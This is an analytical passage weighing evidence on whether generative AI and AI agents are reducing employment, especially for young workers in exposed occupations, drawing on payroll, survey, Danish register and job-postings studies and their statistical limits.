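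Trends before ChatGPT are another reason for caution. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones in the early pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, but the other 17 are harder to attribute to the pandemic because the decline continued for more than three years after the gap had returned to its old level.

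ADP's clients also overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their data with the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percent in the ADP data but only 2.2 percent in the survey. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 percent. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where, in the survey, exposed jobs grew much faster than others. A change in how the Census Bureau weights respondents may account for some of that difference, but the ADP data don't justify applying the 19 percent figure to the whole country.

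Census Bureau research points in the same direction as the payroll data. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that among the new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. ADP's records show little effect on base pay. Both results could be right, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but takes a job in a shop lowers graduates' average earnings without lowering any programmer's salary.

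### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for disruption across the whole labour market. Its researchers, working with Brookings, measured how quickly the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should have been shrinking as a share of employment. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the researchers found no "discernible disruption". The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before generative AI was widely used, and its pace was similar to that seen after computers and then the internet arrived. The Lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

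This doesn't contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of ADP's sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among those exposed young workers is at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 = 1.1 percent of all employment in the sample. Other reasons people change jobs could easily mask a shift of that size spread over three and a half years and hundreds of occupations.

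In *1m+ missing jobs*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, Irwin and Brown (2026) give a much more alarming figure. They estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, on the report's definition, and would have had about 33.4 million if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. The shortfall of 1.5 million is mostly due to firms not hiring people.

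The comparison here is with a trend line, and small changes to that line have a large effect on the gap. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the expected figure for 2026 falls by about 470,000 jobs and the gap shrinks by almost a third. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Their stronger evidence is that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, though this has the same problem as the comparison between bookkeepers and roofers.

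### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

All of these studies infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do, without data on whether their employers use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected that data with Denmark's statistics office in late 2024, surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations such as accounting, software development and customer support. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't.

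Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result also holds for daily users and for people who said they had become much more productive. The first version of the study, from 2025, ruled out effects larger than 1 percent, according to FlowingData (2025).

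Low use doesn't explain the result. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided both chatbots and training, 93 percent of workers had tried one and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks, and some took on new ones such as checking AI output. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' earnings. These switchers may be ambitious people who would have moved anyway, and there are too few of them to raise the average.

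Young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark as well as in the United States, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that in Denmark it fell no faster at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. This is the most important result for the American debate, because the losses should have been larger at those workplaces if chatbots were replacing junior staff directly.

That is strong evidence against the simplest story, but AI could still eliminate jobs at firms that don't use it. The firm described earlier hands half its bookkeeping to AI, gains eight clients and still needs almost ten bookkeepers. If all eight clients came from a rival without AI, the rival needs eight fewer bookkeepers. A researcher comparing the two firms would see steady employment at the one that adopted AI and losses at the other, and might conclude that AI protects jobs when it has eliminated eight. Firms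 might also stop hiring juniors because they expect to use AI later.

In the United States, by contrast, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms that had started recruiting people to integrate generative AI declined relative to other firms. These firms may have adopted AI much more extensively than a Danish employer that encourages staff to use a chatbot. But they inferred adoption from job advertisements, which is less direct than asking workers.

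### Job postings and AI agents

The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, study the period since then, using 34.8 million US job postings from 1,784 publicly traded companies. Their data on AI use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Responses in which the model uses an outside tool, for example to run code or query a database, accounted for 8.5 percent of tokens in September 2025 and 76.8 percent a year later.

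Borri and colleagues don't know which companies use agents, so they infer each company's exposure from its share price:

1. For each week, they calculate how fast agents' token use grew on OpenRouter.
2. Over 26 weeks, they estimate how much the company's share price tends to rise when that growth is faster, after allowing for the stock market as a whole.
3. They rescale the results so that companies can be compared in standard deviations.

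In symbols, the second step is:

company's return = α + β × growth in agent use + γ × market return

A company's exposure is its β. A high β suggests that investors expect the company to do well as agents spread, but doesn't show why. Investors may expect the company to save on staff, or to sell more to companies that use AI.

When exposure to agents was one standard deviation higher, growth in a company's job postings was 2.11 percent lower over six months and 3.20 percent lower over nine. The average company in the sample posts 334 jobs a month, so 2.11 percent is about seven postings. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant relationship with postings once the calculation included exposure to agents.

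The researchers also fixed each company's exposure at its level just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, then tracked job postings. Before the release, companies with high and low exposure did not differ significantly. Over the next six months, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 4.73 percent lower growth in postings. When they also controlled for general AI exposure, the figure was 4.54 percent for non-senior jobs and a statistically insignificant 0.39 percent for senior ones. This gap matches the age pattern in the payroll data, which come from a different source. Advertised wages didn't fall.

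#### What could mislead the stock-return measure

Share prices move for many reasons, and 26 weekly returns are a small sample. The resulting random error usually hides a relationship and seldom creates one. A bigger problem would be another event that moved certain share prices in the same weeks that agent use grew, and later reduced hiring at the same companies. The exposure used for the Claude Code comparison comes from roughly April to September 2025, a period that began with upheaval over US tariffs. Comparing companies within the same industry removes some of this problem, but those companies can still differ greatly in how much they depend on imports.

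It is also unclear how well OpenRouter, which handles about 2 percent of the world's AI tokens, represents agent use in the economy. Agent use on the service rose from 0.60 trillion tokens in April 2025 to 1.51 trillion in May, then dropped to 0.82 trillion in June. Agent use across American companies surely didn't rise and fall that sharply. Weekly growth in agent use on models with downloadable weights also had a correlation of only 0.04 with growth on models without them. The two should have moved together much more if both were tracking the spread of agents through the economy. The link with postings comes mainly from the models without downloadable weights.

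The measure captures something relevant to agents. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in official filings over the next six months, against an average probability of 5.5 percent. General AI exposure predicted these mentions much less well, though companies that mention agents may not be using them.

Finally, a drop in postings doesn't always mean a drop in employment, because a company whose workforce stays the same size posts fewer vacancies if fewer of its staff quit. And since the study compares companies with each other, the 2.11 percent can't be converted into a national total. Workers whom highly exposed companies didn't hire may have found jobs at companies with lower exposure, or at the many employers that aren't listed on the stock market.

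### Layoffs, executives and the unemployment rate

Three simpler indicators get more attention in the news, and all of them are weaker evidence.

**Layoffs that companies attribute to AI.** Brookings notes that a chief executive would rather blame AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Investors also like to hear that a company is using AI to save money. A tally of announced layoffs therefore probably includes many jobs that would have been cut without AI. It also misses every job that a company quietly decided not to fill, which is where the payroll data show the effect. These errors push the tally in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

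**Executives' own estimates.** NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey in which central banks and a university asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. Around 70 percent of firms had adopted AI. The resulting paper, *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to reduce employment by 0.7 percent. These forecasts are at least consistent, since firms need fewer workers when output grows more slowly than productivity. Employees at the same kinds of firm, however, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

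Executives know their firms' hiring plans better than employees do, but they may not know much about AI, which they use for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A simple average across firms can also mislead, because it gives small firms the same weight as large ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a second survey, found that large companies expect AI to shrink their workforces and small ones expect modest growth. If 90 firms with ten employees each expect to grow by 1 percent, and ten firms with 1,000 employees each expect to shrink by 2 percent, the average firm expects growth of 0.7 percent, but total employment would fall by about 1.8 percent if every forecast were right.

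The national unemployment rate fell to 4.03 percent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, even though payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs. Berger (2026) explains in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the labour force is growing so slowly that even weak job growth keeps unemployment steady or brings it down. The low rate shows that mass unemployment has not begun, but it can't show whether firms are hiring fewer juniors, because a young person who takes a worse job or returns to university isn't counted as unemployed. Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment also has several years left to run.

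The same report shows how monthly figures can mislead anyone searching them for signs of AI. Berger shows that many people who had been unemployed for only a short time found work. Those who remained had been looking for longer, so the typical search among the unemployed reached 12.2 weeks, the longest in five years. On its own, that figure could be mistaken for a sign of a labour market in trouble.

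### How long a 3.9 percent fall would take to notice

In Anthropic's substantial scenario, employment in cognitive occupations falls by 3.9 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Spread evenly over those 42 months, the decline is about 0.093 percent a month. The United States has roughly 100 million cognitive workers, so it would lose about 93,000 of these jobs each month.

The official figures on occupations come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Total employment has to change by around 600,000 in a month before statisticians can be reasonably confident that the change isn't due to sampling error. The threshold for cognitive jobs alone would be somewhat different, but if we take 600,000 as a rough guide, the scenario's monthly fall is less than a sixth of what the survey can detect.

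Waiting helps, because the losses accumulate and the sampling error doesn't. At an even pace, the total would pass 600,000 in seven months. Two things make that too optimistic. The margin is wider for months that are far apart, because the survey has replaced most of its households by then. It might be 1.2 million. And the scenario doesn't proceed at an even pace. AI's share of work rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 3.9 percent at the start of 2028 and 12 percent at the start of 2030, so less than a quarter of the increase comes in the first 18 months. If employment follows the same path, the loss by the start of 2028 is:

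3.9 × (3.9 − 1.4) ÷ (12 − 1.4) = 0.9 percent, or about 920,000 jobs

That would still be within a margin of 1.2 million, so the United States could be on course for the substantial scenario for a year and a half without the household survey showing a statistically significant fall.

Averaging several months reduces sampling error, but not the error introduced each January, when the survey adopts new population estimates without revising its older figures. Berger notes that the published numbers show the labour force shrinking by a million over the past year, while a consistent series shows it growing by 337,000. If 62 percent of that 1.3 million discrepancy fell on cognitive workers, it would be about 830,000 people, almost as many as the scenario's entire loss by 2028. Forecasters can avoid most of this error by tracking cognitive workers' *share* of employment, which depends much less on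 the population estimate.

Even perfect data would not show what would have happened without AI. In Anthropic's model, cognitive employment stays flat without AI. If it would in fact have grown by 0.5 percent a year, AI could have exactly the effect in the scenario and cognitive employment would fall by only 2.2 percent in the published figures. A forecast that "cognitive employment will fall by 3.9 percent" would then be wrong, even though the predicted effect of AI was correct.

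Payroll records can reveal an effect much earlier because they cover millions of workers and let researchers isolate the group in which it is largest. A 19 percent shortfall among exposed young workers is visible long before a 1 percent change in total employment. However, ADP's clients may not be representative of employers nationwide.

### What a null result rules out

A study that finds no significant effect shows only that the effect is probably within a certain range. For example, the national survey found a 2.2 percent shortfall for exposed young workers. This was not statistically significant, and the range ran from a 5.5 percent shortfall to a 1.1 percent advantage. The survey therefore can't rule out a 5 percent shortfall, which would matter a great deal to new graduates. But it is evidence against a national gap as large as ADP's 13.2 percent, unless the weighting is badly wrong.

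According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's own study of unemployment would have clearly shown a rise from 3 to 6 percent in the most exposed quarter of occupations, and it found no such rise. This similarly rules out what the researchers called a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", but not a much smaller rise. The study also provides little evidence about people who stopped looking for work.

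The Danish limit of 2 percent is the tightest, but a useful technology could still have an effect smaller than that. If a chatbot saves someone 3 percent of their working time and a third of the value reaches their pay, their earnings rise by 1 percent, and the study would probably report no effect.

Brookings concludes from the research up to early 2026 that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. One reason is that studies with similar designs have reached different results. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, using the household survey, found that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations. Another is that fewer than a fifth of American firms used AI, so studies of adopters covered unusual firms. The case for an effect on young workers has become stronger since then, because the payroll gap has kept widening and job postings show a similar pattern.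 But the review's objection about causes still applies to both the payroll and job-postings data.

#### Slow adoption or small effects

Suppose AI has so far reduced employment in an occupation by 1 percent. Two very different situations could produce that figure:

| | Slow adoption | Small effects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work at firms that use AI heavily | 10% | 50% |
| Fall in employment at those firms | 10% | 2% |
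| Fall in the occupation today | 1% | 1% |
| Fall if every firm used AI heavily | 10% | 2% |

Aggregate employment data can't show whether slow adoption is delaying AI's effects on employment or the effects are small, although these explanations imply futures that differ by a factor of five. Comparing firms that use AI heavily with those that use it lightly can help distinguish them. If adoption is the bottleneck, employment should already be falling at the firms that use AI most, and national employment should follow as other firms catch up. If the effects are small, even the heaviest users should show little change.

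The Danish study is evidence that chatbots had small effects up to the end of 2024, because it found none even among daily users and at workplaces that had invested in the tools. Nobody has yet done a comparable study of agents, which can finish work that chatbots only helped with. The job postings suggest that agents' effects may be different, but that analysis uses share prices to guess which companies are affected. Linking companies' spending on agents to their payroll records would be a considerable improvement.

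Companies choose whether to adopt agents, and a growing firm may buy agents while also hiring people, which would hide any jobs that the agents replaced. The cleanest test would be for a large employer to give agents to a randomly chosen half of its offices, and to the rest a year later. If junior hiring fell only in the offices with agents, neither interest rates nor remote work could explain the decline. The results would not include jobs lost at competitors, so researchers would also need to track employment across the industry.
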